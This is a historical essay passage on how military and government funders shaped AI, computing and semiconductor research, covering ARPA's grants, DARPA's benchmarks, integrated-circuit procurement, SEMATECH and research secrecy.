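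Only a few institutions got this freedom. The NSF had to consider spreading money around the country, but ARPA could concentrate on MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office from 1966, couldn't remember ever funding an individual's work. He thought individuals could find support elsewhere. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and that most of it went to MIT and Stanford. Licklider had taught at MIT before he joined ARPA, and later returned there to run Project MAC.

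A funder that picks people it trusts has less need to tell them what to do. Such selection resembles Holman and Bruner's simulation, in which a company changed a field by supporting researchers whose methods already suited the company. The leaders of the three favoured laboratories all worked on symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. Symbolic AI then dominated the field for decades, while Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons, early networks of simulated neurons and distant ancestors of today's AI models, received much less attention. But the Navy had paid for the perceptrons, so the military had funded both approaches, and researchers also had technical reasons to doubt the small networks of the time.

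AI and time-sharing both began without ARPA. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field, and researchers from IBM and Bell Laboratories helped to organise it. IBM's interest soon cooled, and an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, according to the National Research Council. An NSF grant supported the design of MIT's first time-sharing system, which Project MAC later took over. These cases suggest that without ARPA people would still have worked on both subjects, but on a much smaller scale. In AI, at least, military money sustained research that IBM had decided not to pursue.

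### Was it freedom?

Two 1996 books give different impressions of ARPA's computing office. In *The Closed World*, Paul Edwards argued that ARPA had drawn AI into an attempt to enclose the United States in "an impenetrable bubble of high technology". He thought military concerns with command and control had fundamentally shaped Licklider's vision of interactive computing. In *Transforming Computer Technology*, Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill looked more closely at how the office was run. They found that Licklider and his immediate successors supported work ranging from theorem-proving to graphics. The research categories were so broad that, in the National Research Council's judgement, the leading AI researchers could regard their work as "essentially unfettered by immediate applications" for the first 10 to 15 years.

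Haigh's view, in Communications of the ACM, is closer to Norberg and O'Neill's. He is inclined to see the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. He also quotes Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT and became a critic of the field, as writing that if AI was a servant of the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master".

Edwards's argument can hold even if nobody at the Pentagon gave orders. SAGE operators were using screens and pointing with light pens years before Licklider had money to spend. Two of his successors, Ivan Sutherland and Lawrence Roberts, came from Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT had created to develop SAGE. People who had seen a computer respond to an operator at once may naturally have wanted the same for everybody. If so, an air defence project influenced what they thought a computer was for, and they chose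 to carry that idea into civilian life.

The office began its work on computer networks freely, and military needs later shaped part of it. Roland and Shiman write that it developed the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, without direct military support or demand, because its managers thought that linking computers made technical sense. The armed forces became interested once it worked, but ships, aircraft and moving headquarters could not connect by wire. Robert Kahn, who joined the office in 1972, therefore worked on sending data by radio and satellite, and then had to connect networks that followed different rules. He and Vinton Cerf designed the protocols that let a message pass from one network to another, which became the basis of the internet. The military's need to communicate on the move helped prompt this work, but the protocols were just as useful to civilians.

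Motives are hard to establish decades later. A better test of the researchers' freedom is what happened when their funders became less generous.

### When the funders changed their minds

Machine translation was the first part of AI to suffer from depending on so few funders. Military and intelligence agencies had supported it generously because they hoped to read foreign documents quickly. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the Department of Defense, the NSF and the CIA, published a damning report on the field's progress. American funding then dried up, and researchers had no other funders to turn to.

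In 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function". Senator Mike Mansfield thought that other agencies, such as the NSF, should support basic research. The rule was short-lived, but the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply. Some programme managers expected only to rewrite their project descriptions, and no doubt many did. Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office at the time, recalled that its submissions to Congress on AI stressed "the possible impact" rather than the theory.

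ARPA became DARPA in 1972, when it added "Defense" to its name. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, complained that the agency had turned into "NSF West". For every proposal, he asked how success would be measured and what the "mid-term" exams would be. According to Roland and Shiman, he recalled a delegation of AI researchers telling him that his job was to "get the money to the good people" and ask no questions, which he refused to do. Kahn's networks did well under him because their military uses were easy to explain, but much of AI did badly.

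According to Roland and Shiman, the computing office spent about 60% of its money on basic research at the start of the 1970s and planned to spend 42% in 1980. They attribute most of the drop to Heilmeier. The National Research Council says that more than half of the money already went to applied work in the early 1970s, which would put more of the responsibility on Congress and Heilmeier's predecessors.

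AI research in Britain suffered a similar setback from a civilian funder. The Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review the field. In his 1973 report, he approved of practical work on automation and of using computers to study the brain, but opposed the ambitious research meant to unite the two in a science of machine intelligence. Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI. A field that relies on one funder can evidently lose its support even if that funder is civilian.

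Haigh's figures don't support the popular description of the rest of the 1970s as an "AI winter". The main American membership group for AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978, much faster than its parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery. Membership measures interest rather than research, and many members probably worked in other fields. But the National Research Council also found that DARPA's funding for AI at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell. DARPA did demand more reports and more tangible results, and it moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had built a robot called Shakey. DARPA's new priorities seem to have affected which kinds of AI research people did more than how many people did it.

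Funding for AI returned in the 1980s with more conditions. Japan had announced a national programme to build intelligent computers, President Reagan was increasing defence spending, and in 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing programme. Over ten years it spent an extra $1 billion on chips, computer designs and AI software, which its planners hoped to combine into machine intelligence. Kahn, who by then ran the computing office, wanted to develop the technology broadly and let military uses follow. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted to start with particular military uses and develop whatever they required. Congress would pay only for a plan with concrete objectives and milestones (Salisbury, 2020, *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*), and Cooper's approach prevailed. The final plan promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an automated assistant for pilots,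 and the Navy a system to help manage battles.

Federal spending on basic AI research rose from $44 million in 1984 to $86 million in 1988. Spending on applied AI research tripled over the same period, from about $62 million to $188 million, so the basic share fell from 42% to 31%. Some researchers later called the 1980s "years of distraction" because demonstrations had committed them to promises that were too concrete.

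The programme did not produce machine intelligence. Its researchers made progress on narrow problems, but a vision system that could guide a vehicle was no use in a factory. Budget cuts began at the end of 1985, and by 1990 DARPA's plans no longer included the AI goals. It is hard to say how much the milestones contributed to this failure, since researchers with more freedom did not build general machine intelligence in those years either.

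DARPA had commissioned Roland and Shiman to write the history of the programme. A new office director then decided to withdraw the money, reasoning that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. The historians never got complete access to DARPA's records and relied heavily on papers from former employees' attics and garages.

### Shared tests and scores

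Strategic Computing had more success with speech and language, where DARPA also changed how researchers judged each other's work. The change grew out of a dispute over an earlier programme. In 1971 Roberts started a five-year effort, at $3 million a year, to build a computer that could understand continuous speech. He wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words, but his advisers persuaded him to accept 1,000. When the systems were ready in 1976, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled the details of the test in advance. Some people at DARPA thought the programme had failed, and the agency ended it without the planned second phase.

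When DARPA returned to speech recognition research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. The agency and the National Bureau of Standards held annual evaluations on common tasks and materials. In such a test, every team develops its system on one set of recordings and is scored on another set it has not seen. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says 1,000 words and the system gets 50 wrong, leaves out 20 and inserts 10, its error rate is 8%. A lower rate is a better result, whatever method the system uses.

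The annual tests helped people with unfashionable ideas, because a common score made it much harder to ignore a method that worked. During the 1970s programme, most teams tried to give their systems knowledge of grammar and of what a speaker was likely to mean. James and Janet Baker, two doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon, relied only on statistics, such as how often one word follows another, and their system soon began to outperform the others. Statistical methods might have won without the tests, since the Bakers did this before the tests existed and IBM kept working on speech after DARPA had stopped. But according to the National Research Council, every participant in the tests rapidly adopted the most successful techniques. AT&T, Cambridge University and a French laboratory also took part, so the tests influenced researchers well beyond DARPA's own contractors.

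The disadvantage was that a good idea no longer counted for much if it scored poorly on the tests. HEARSAY-II, another speech system from Carnegie Mellon, had separate programs for different kinds of knowledge, which shared hypotheses on a common "blackboard". HARPY did better on the test, but the blackboard was a significant advance for AI in general. Researchers who judged work only by error rates would have had little reason to notice it. The National Research Council thought the annual tests might have narrowed the range of approaches, and some critics saw them as a sign that DARPA was losing interest in basic research.

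Research on written language went through a similar change. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) cites an earlier study by Gururaja and others, which found that the Pentagon's move from "patient" funding to shared benchmarks had changed the field's direction and culture. Like the Netflix prize, a benchmark leaves researchers free to choose their methods while the funder decides what counts as improvement. Researchers may experience this as freedom, but it gives the funder more influence over results than Licklider had with his broad grants.

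### What the Pentagon has asked for since 2007

For the same paper, Widder and colleagues collected 7,187 documents from US defence agencies' calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023, used software to search and group them, and read a selection closely. Even calls for basic research often mentioned the battlefield. One fellowship for university professors invited "blue sky" ideas but required them to be "related to long-term national security needs". Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic" lets academics avoid thinking about what the military will do with their work.

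They also found that researchers influenced the agencies, and they call this two-way relationship "mutual enlistment". Agencies adopted whatever methods were popular with researchers, usually soon after those methods became prominent in academic work. In a typical call for proposals, an agency praised a method's past successes and then pointed to a remaining problem that the military needed to solve. This suited both sides, because researchers could keep their favourite methods and the agencies could direct them to new problems.

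Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and underlies today's leading AI models, is an example of the Pentagon following the field rather than directing it. In a 2018 call for proposals, the Pentagon criticized deep learning's "crippling fragility", and in several calls from those years it told applicants not to use the technique. Other researchers and companies went ahead with it. By about 2020 the Pentagon had begun to treat AI as inevitable in its calls, although it still listed many of the same weaknesses. In the 1960s, doubts like these at ARPA could have held back the whole field, but by 2018 AI had other funders.

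Researchers in other subjects may have felt more pressure. In 2016 the fellowship programme's neuroscience section called for devices that would connect brains to machines and help people recover from brain injuries. In later years it called for such devices to connect soldiers with AI systems, and it presented brain research largely as a source of ideas for AI. Widder and colleagues, who openly criticise military research, describe their findings as indicative, not as a survey. They studied what the agencies requested, not which projects won money or what those projects published. As in the European and American health programmes, the wording of proposals may have changed more than the research itself.

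## In semiconductors, did buying chips matter more than paying for research?

Engineers can control how well a semiconductor, such as silicon or germanium, carries an electric current. A transistor is a semiconductor device that switches or amplifies a current, and an integrated circuit, or chip, combines many transistors and other parts on one piece of material. The US armed services paid for research on transistors and chips, as they had for research in physics and computing. They also bought the finished devices, often in large numbers and at high prices. Accounts of research spending leave out these purchases, known as procurement, yet a company that expects large orders may pay for research itself, as Hughes probably did with the laser.

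### Who paid for the transistor?

Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in late 1947 with its own money. AT&T wanted something better than the relays and repeaters in its network, and its own demand was large enough to justify the research. The closest competitors were physicists at Purdue University, funded by the Army Signal Corps. Mowery's *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software* retells a story from June 1948, when the Bell team privately showed its device to military researchers. William Shockley of Bell anxiously asked a Signal Corps scientist whether Purdue already had it. Purdue did not, but was probably only six months away. If that guess was right, military money would have produced a transistor soon afterwards.

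The services then helped pay for the transistor's development. According to the National Research Council, the Department of Defense supported about 25% of transistor research at Bell Laboratories during the 1950s. The historian Thomas Misa, in *Military Needs, Commercial Realities, and the Development of the Transistor* (1985), put the military share at about half in the peak years around 1953 to 1955. Both figures could be right if the first is an average for the decade, since with steady total spending, a share of 50% in three years and 14% in the other seven would average about 25%. Mowery gives a similar figure for the whole semiconductor industry, where federal money paid for nearly 25% of research and development in the late 1950s.

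At first, most of the military's development contracts paid for manufacturing. By 1953 the Pentagon was funding pilot production lines at five companies. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) reports that the Signal Corps committed another $14 million in 1956 to improving transistor production at twelve firms, and that the firms themselves paid for the plant and equipment.

The services' requirements also influenced which material companies studied. The first transistors used germanium, which worked over too narrow a range of temperatures for many weapons. Texas Instruments, which had licensed the transistor from Bell, started selling silicon transistors in 1954, and the military soon used them in radar and missiles. Civilian users had less reason to switch, and silicon devices did not overtake germanium ones in production until 1966. Silicon later proved much better for integrated circuits, so the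 industry would probably have adopted it eventually. But military buyers gave companies a reason to solve its manufacturing problems in the 1950s.

### What the services paid to have invented

A 1952 study found that vacuum tube problems kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. Transistors were more reliable, but military equipment was becoming more complicated. The B-58 bomber of the 1950s had about twelve times as many active electronic components as the wartime B-17, and every component needed connections that could fail. If each connection has a 99.99% chance of surviving a mission, the chance that all of them survive is 90% in a machine with 1,000 connections but only 37% in one with 10,000.

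Each service tried a different solution. The Navy had already spent about $5 million on Tinkertoy, a mechanised way of assembling stacks of parts around a vacuum tube. By the time Tinkertoy was finished, the transistor had made it obsolete. The Army adapted the idea to transistors with its micro-modules, which were stacks of tiny components joined by wires running up the sides. Radio & TV News' *Micro-Modules* (1958) describes an early $5 million contract with the electronics company RCA, and by 1963 the Army had spent $26 million on the programme. The modules were smaller and more reliable than other transistor circuits, but they were still made of separate parts that had to be connected.

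The Air Force wanted to eliminate individual components altogether. Its approach, which it called molecular electronics, was to make a single piece of solid material do the work of a whole circuit, with no identifiable transistor or resistor inside. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Integrated Circuit*, the idea came from MIT professor Arthur von Hippel, who proposed arranging materials at the molecular level to perform electronic functions.

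Most companies were unenthusiastic in 1957, but Westinghouse was interested. Air Force officers proposed spending about $2 million there over ten months. Scientists and the Pentagon's advisory group on electron tubes objected that the plan rested on "abstract" requirements rather than scientific fact. The Pentagon overruled them, and work began in April 1959. Within a year Westinghouse demonstrated a phonograph whose preamplifier was the size of a match head, and Electronics World's *Molecular Electronics* (1960) reported plans for a complete radio receiver in perhaps another year. By 1964 Westinghouse was a significant seller of chips, but they were integrated circuits, with recognisable transistors and resistors.

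### What the companies invented

Jack Kilby, an engineer at Texas Instruments, realised in the summer of 1958 that resistors and capacitors could be made of semiconductor material too. On 12 September he demonstrated a circuit with all its components on a single bar of germanium. Slomovic writes that Kilby worked without government funding but knew the government was interested. His circuit didn't fit any of the services' research programmes.

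Kilby made his circuits by hand, which was impractical for mass production. At Fairchild Semiconductor, Robert Noyce saw how to make integrated circuits with the company's new planar process, in which a layer of oxide protects the surface of the silicon and metal connections run over the top. He filed for a patent in July 1959, and Fairchild announced its first integrated circuits in 1961.

The Air Force claimed much of the credit for integrated circuits. In the foreword to the Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, written about 1965, General Bernard Schriever attributed their birth and growth to Pentagon policy, his own command's management and industry's "spirited response". But according to the body of the report, Kilby had working circuits before the Air Force offered him a development programme, and Fairchild developed its own without government support. The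 Air Force has a better claim to have helped after the invention. It gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract in 1959 to design and make silicon circuits, and another at the end of 1960 to work out how to produce them.

These contracts may also have influenced companies that did not get one. The Air Force Systems Command quotes an engineer, A. P. Stern, who wrote in 1964 that the Pentagon's few large contracts had stimulated the winners' competitors, who preferred entering the field at their own expense "to being left behind". If Stern was right, government research money caused some of the research that companies paid for themselves, an effect economists call crowding in. Nobody measured how large this effect was.

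The record of military research contracts is rather poor. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study that concluded that almost none of the major semiconductor innovations had come directly from defence-sponsored projects. These projects also led to far fewer patents than commercial research. Patents are an incomplete measure because much of the money went into making existing devices cheaper and more reliable, but the contrast with the inventions at Bell, Texas Instruments and Fairchild is still large. The services mostly chose a technical approach and then paid companies to pursue it. The Air Force did not compare this method with open calls, in which firms proposed their own projects, until decades later.

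### Apollo and Minuteman

Private customers were sceptical of the new circuits. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against using them in its System/360 computers. But in 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile.

The first working version of the Apollo computer, which MIT engineers built in 1962 with magnetic cores and separate transistors, filled six refrigerator-sized cabinets. One of the engineers, Eldon Hall, had been following Texas Instruments' circuits but was disappointed by their progress, according to the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*. He turned to Fairchild's Micrologic, so the order went to the company that had developed its circuits without a government research contract.

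The Air Force wanted Minuteman II to fly further than the first Minuteman without reducing its payload or reliability. Its engineers could either develop an expensive new propulsion system or make the guidance electronics lighter. The contractor, Autonetics, compared thin-film circuits, micro-modules and integrated circuits. It chose integrated circuits, even though the Army's $26 million programme had developed micro-modules for this kind of job.

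Until 1964, the government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies sold. The figures below are from the economist John Tilton's 1971 history of the industry, and Slomovic reproduces all of them except the prices. Government purchases include those by NASA and several civilian agencies, and the figures for the first three years are partly estimates.

| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Government share | Average price |
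|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | $2.33 |

Some prices fell faster than the average. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that many circuits had cost more than $100 at first, and that industrial customers could by then buy a flip-flop, a simple memory circuit, for a dollar.

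Companies learned to make chips more cheaply by making more of them. Mowery cites Tilton's estimate that production costs fell by 20–30% each time the total number ever made doubled. Dividing sales by average price gives about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and a running total of about 240 million by the end of 1968, or between eleven and twelve doublings. At Tilton's rate, that many doublings would have reduced the price of a $50 circuit to between $0.80 and $3.80, and the actual average price was $2.33. About nine of the doublings came before the end of 1966, while the government was still buying more than half of each year's output by value. Commercial customers eventually bought far more circuits, but they arrived after most of the learning had taken place.

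### How a customer steers research

From 1962 to 1968 the government spent about $400 million on integrated circuits, many times what it had spent on micro-modules or molecular electronics. Mowery compares the prospect of such orders to a prize, because it led Texas Instruments to invest its own funds in meeting military requirements. The military services knew how light and reliable a guidance computer had to be, though they had been wrong about which technology would meet those requirements.

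The planar process at Fairchild shows how a buyer can influence even the details of research. Christophe Lécuyer, in *Making Silicon Valley* (2006), connects it to an earlier order for transistors for the first Minuteman missile, for which Autonetics demanded extreme reliability. Fairchild's transistors had exposed surfaces, and a loose particle inside the metal case could cause a short circuit. Jean Hoerni, a physicist at Fairchild, solved the problem by leaving the oxide layer on the silicon. Most engineers had thought the oxide was a contaminant that should be washed off. Nobody at the Air Force had asked for research on oxides, but the layer that made the transistors reliable also gave Noyce a surface on which to lay his connections.

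Military purchasing also affected which firms did research. In 1959 new semiconductor firms received only 22% of federal research and development contracts but made 63% of the industry's sales. The government gave research money mainly to established electronics companies, but it was willing to buy from firms with little or no record as military suppliers. It also required a "second source", another company able to make an identical chip in case the first supplier failed to deliver. Firms had to share designs and manufacturing knowledge to meet this requirement, so it spread research results between competitors.

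Slomovic thinks Texas Instruments, Kilby's employer, was apparently aiming only at military buyers. Mowery argues instead that the company saw the commercial potential from the beginning, since one of its first demonstrations was a small computer. But the Air Force had paid for that computer, so it is weak evidence of commercial intent. Slomovic's claim is probably too strong as well, because the company could have pursued military buyers first while expecting commercial customers later.

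Europe offers a rough comparison. Defence ministries there gave most of their research money and orders to established suppliers. Their research contracts went to government and university laboratories more often than in the United States, and had less connection with products. Britain was also retreating from missile and space programmes just as the United States was expanding its own. G. W. A. Dummer, an engineer at Britain's radar laboratory, had described electronic equipment in "a solid block with no connecting wires" in 1952, six years before Kilby built an integrated circuit, but he had no customer like Minuteman. European companies also had a smaller home market for computers, so procurement can't explain the whole difference.

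Government customers bought almost everything the integrated-circuit industry sold in its first three years. Counting only grants and contracts would miss this, and would make Kilby's and Noyce's circuits look like privately funded research that had little to do with the military. But the government did not set the research agenda of every company that sold to it. The microprocessor, which Intel introduced in 1971, came from a project to make chips for a Japanese calculator company, and the military had no part in it.

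### When the Pentagon became a small customer

Across all semiconductor devices, including separate transistors, the government's share of American sales fell from 48% in 1960 to 12% in 1977. The Pentagon's spending on chips was still rising, but commercial makers were losing interest in selling to it. Military chips had to survive unusual temperatures and radiation, pass special reliability tests and remain available for as long as a weapon was in service.

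The Pentagon responded by funding research through its Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme, which ran through the 1980s and cost more than $900 million. The Defense Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992) wrote that the programme absorbed virtually all of the department's research and development money for silicon in that period. The programme met the technical goals of its first phase, but few of the new chips got into weapons, because the services designed and bought equipment so slowly. An analyst quoted by the National Research Council concluded that "R&D could not solve a procurement problem." Intel refused to take part, partly because it feared that security rules would restrict what it could sell.

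Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) also finds that the programme produced no major technical advances, but credits it with pushing American chipmakers towards long-term research. Slomovic's work gives this some support, since she found that companies outside the programme, such as General Electric and Raytheon, had started similar work with their own money. But she thought the programme's chips were the next logical step for the industry, in which case those companies might have done the work anyway.

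DARPA had more success in the same period by paying for both research and purchases. It supported work at Stanford on a powerful computer for a single user, which led to the founding of Sun Microsystems in 1982. It also gave universities money to buy such computers, and these purchases made up 80% of Sun's sales in its first year.

### When companies pool their research

By the late 1970s American chipmakers were worried about Japan. From 1976 to 1980 the Japanese government and five companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, ran a joint project on very large scale integration (VLSI), which meant making chips with far more components than earlier ones. The government paid roughly 40% of the budget of about 70 billion yen. Researchers from all five companies worked together in one laboratory on problems that every chipmaker faced, such as drawing finer patterns and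 growing better silicon crystals. The companies did most of the work closer to products in their own laboratories. Pooling money therefore favoured research on tools and materials, which competitors could share without giving away their designs.

In 1982, American companies created the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which collects fees from its members and funds academic research on silicon technology. This gave the companies some influence over what students learned. In 1987, 14 companies set up SEMATECH to improve chip manufacturing. Congress added $100 million a year from 1988, which it channelled through DARPA because it considered chip production vital to defence.

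Slomovic reported that, at the start, some people in industry feared the government would try to direct the research, and some in government feared the results wouldn't meet military specifications. The equipment market changed SEMATECH's agenda the most. SEMATECH had planned to develop new manufacturing processes itself, but Japanese equipment makers were gaining about three percentage points of market share a year, and American chipmakers were planning to buy most of their machines from them. SEMATECH soon decided to concentrate on helping American suppliers. It funded their research and persuaded its members to agree on one set of specifications, so suppliers no longer had to satisfy each company separately. The change also suited members that competed with each other, because they could all use better machines without revealing how they made their chips.

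By 1992 American equipment makers had 53% of the world market and Japanese ones 38%. The proportion of chips from American production lines that were usable had risen from 60% to 84% in five years. The National Research Council counts SEMATECH as one of several causes. American companies were also strong in microprocessors, which were becoming more important relative to memory chips, and a 1986 trade agreement had restricted Japanese sales.

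*High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), by the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, tested whether SEMATECH made its members spend more on research. Total spending should rise if membership committed companies to research that would also benefit their competitors, and fall if it let them share work that each would otherwise have done alone. Irwin and Klenow compared members' research spending, as a share of sales, with that of other American chip companies before and after SEMATECH began, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected the whole industry. Members spent about 9%, or $300 million a year, less than the comparison predicted. Irwin and Klenow took this as evidence of sharing, and reasoned that members who were saving so much would probably replace the federal money if it stopped.

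The main difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. Members were mostly large and established, while many non-members were young and growing fast, so the two groups' spending might have diverged anyway. The measure is research spending as a share of sales, so it can also fall when a company's sales grow and its research spending stays the same. Non-members could buy the improved equipment too, so they are not a clean comparison group. A fall in total spending also doesn't show which research the companies dropped. They may have stopped duplicating each other's work, as Irwin and Klenow believed, or given up lines of research that differed in useful ways.

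In 1995 SEMATECH announced that it would give up federal money and rely on its members' fees, much as Irwin and Klenow's reasoning would suggest. It wanted to escape the yearly uncertainty of federal budgets and to work more easily with foreign companies. It also wanted more freedom to set its own research agenda, although DARPA's managers had been pleased to find many of their own objectives in its strategic plan.

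## When did funders make research secret, and when did they keep it open?

SEMATECH's members shared research on chipmaking machines but kept their chip designs to themselves, and governments that fund research have faced a similar choice about what to share. One would expect a funder to require secrecy when rivals could use the results and it controls the people who produce them, and to allow publication when it needs outsiders to use or improve the results. Most of the best-known American cases fit this pattern, but in nuclear physics the physicists tried to impose secrecy on themselves before any funder asked for it.

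### Nuclear physics and information that is "born secret"

In early 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. The split releases more neutrons, which might split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who feared a German bomb, asked his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and after it published its papers, the others published too. *Restricted Data* (2021), Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, begins in 1939.

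A second attempt in 1940 worked better. With Europe at war, American journals began sending papers on uranium to a committee of scientists, which could ask authors to delay publication. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

Nuclear secrecy was voluntary until the US Army took over the bomb project in 1942. Congress made secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a legal category called Restricted Data. The definition, quoted in Physics World's review of Wellerstein's book, began with "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" and also covered making fissionable material and using it to generate power.

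Information normally becomes secret when an official decides to classify it. Wellerstein points out that the 1946 act could be read as making information about nuclear weapons "born secret", whoever produces it. On that reading, a professor who worked out a bomb design at home, without government money, could not legally share it.

The government wanted this secrecy to secure its monopoly on nuclear weapons, according to Rindzevičiūtė's (2023) introduction to a roundtable on Wellerstein's book. It could enforce the secrecy because it owned the fissionable material, paid most of the people who worked with it, and could end a nuclear physicist's career by refusing a security clearance. Secrecy could also protect the AEC from embarrassment, as when the agency left studies of reactor accidents unpublished. Soviet spies still obtained secrets about the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own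 in 1949.

The government had much less power over people it did not pay. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government persuaded a judge to block it, but eventually dropped the case. Morland had no clearance and no access to Restricted Data. The Physics Today article *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether something he could work out for himself had really been a secret, and whether the government had leaked it by trying to suppress his drawings.

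### Why Bell shared the transistor

Bell Laboratories also kept the transistor secret at first. After its physicists invented the device in December 1947, Mervin Kelly, one of its senior managers, declared the work "Bell Labs confidential". According to *True Genius* (Hoddeson, 2002), Kelly imitated the procedures of the wartime bomb project and gave the work a code name. Bell filed its main patents in June 1948 and then prepared to tell the press.

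Before Bell showed the transistor to the press, it had to deal with the armed services, which might want to classify it. On 23 June 1948 Ralph Bown of Bell demonstrated the device to a group of officers and told them that the press would see the same demonstration a week later. PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999) explains that he deliberately did not ask for permission. If the services wanted secrecy, they would have to raise the subject themselves. Some officers did want to keep the transistor secret, at least until they knew what it could do, but nobody told Bell to stop.

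The transistor doesn't fit the expected pattern well, because the armed services had a military reason to keep it secret and might have been able to do so. The default seems to have mattered a great deal. Information about weapons stayed secret under the Atomic Energy Act unless an official released it, whereas the transistor would become public unless an official intervened within a week.

Bell then released its knowledge in stages. In September 1951 it held a five-day symposium with the armed services, who helped choose the guests. Nearly 300 people came, more than 100 of them from the services and other government agencies. The material was "restricted", according to Bell Telephone Record's *1951 Transistor Symposium* (1951), so everyone there had to be an American citizen or have military clearance. The guests learned what transistors could do but little about how to make them.

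For that, a company had to pay $25,000 for a patent licence, which Bell counted towards future royalties. In April 1952 more than 100 representatives of the licensees came from the United States and abroad for a nine-day course that included a tour of Bell's transistor factory. The Computer History Museum's *1952* says they came from 40 companies, although PBS counts 26. The companies included Texas Instruments, which was then little known.

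Bell had good reasons to teach other companies. Jack Morton, who led its development work on transistors, argued for sharing because Bell's parent, AT&T, would benefit from better transistors whoever improved them. The government had also filed an antitrust suit in January 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. According to PBS, Kelly wanted to show that Bell shared its inventions willingly. The lawsuit therefore made openness more valuable to Bell, and nobody knows how much the company would have shared without it.

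### What happened when Bell's patents became free

The Department of Defense took Bell's side in the lawsuit because it relied on the company's research. It helped Bell get the case suspended during the Korean War, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson later wrote that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The two sides settled in January 1956 through a consent decree, an agreement enforced by a court. The decree let Bell keep Western Electric but barred it from every business except telecommunications. It also required Bell to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3% of all American patents then in force, without charge to almost anyone who asked.

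Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the decree to measure how much Bell's patents had held back other inventors. A new patent must cite the earlier ones it builds on, so they counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents owned by others. They matched each Bell patent with patents from the same year and technical class that had the same number of citations up to 1949.

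From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited Bell's patents and the comparison group equally often. Citations to Bell's patents rose above the comparison group in 1955, a year before the decree, probably because Bell had already offered to license its patents. The increase over about five years was 17%, or roughly 1,000 citations. Small, young companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of it. They cited the average Bell patent 0.058 times a year, 32% more than the 0.044 predicted from the comparison group. Large, established companies increased their citations by only about 6%.

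Telecommunications was the exception. The decree let inventors there use Bell's patents, but they had hardly anyone to sell to, because Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. The Department of Defense had helped preserve this arrangement by opposing a break-up, so its influence may have limited research in the industry where Bell was strongest.

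Bell was already licensing the transistor on standard terms in 1952, so the effect of standard terms can be compared with that of free licensing. Citations to patents by the transistor's inventors and their collaborators began to rise in 1953, and the average increase was about 52%. They did not jump again in 1956, when the royalty fell from 2% to nothing, which suggests that a predictable licence mattered more than a free one. However, Watzinger and colleagues warn that such an exceptional invention might have attracted more follow-on work than the comparison patents anyway.

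Anyone could already read patents before 1956, so the study measures the effect of permission to use knowledge, not of publishing it. A company can publish its results and still control how others use them, as DuPont did with the OncoMouse.

### Why ARPA wanted its researchers to publish

In the 1960s, ARPA encouraged the computing researchers it funded to publish, as the National Research Council notes. It paid for so much computing research that it could have made secrecy a condition of its contracts instead. It also funded large projects in which people from several institutions worked together and learned each other's methods.

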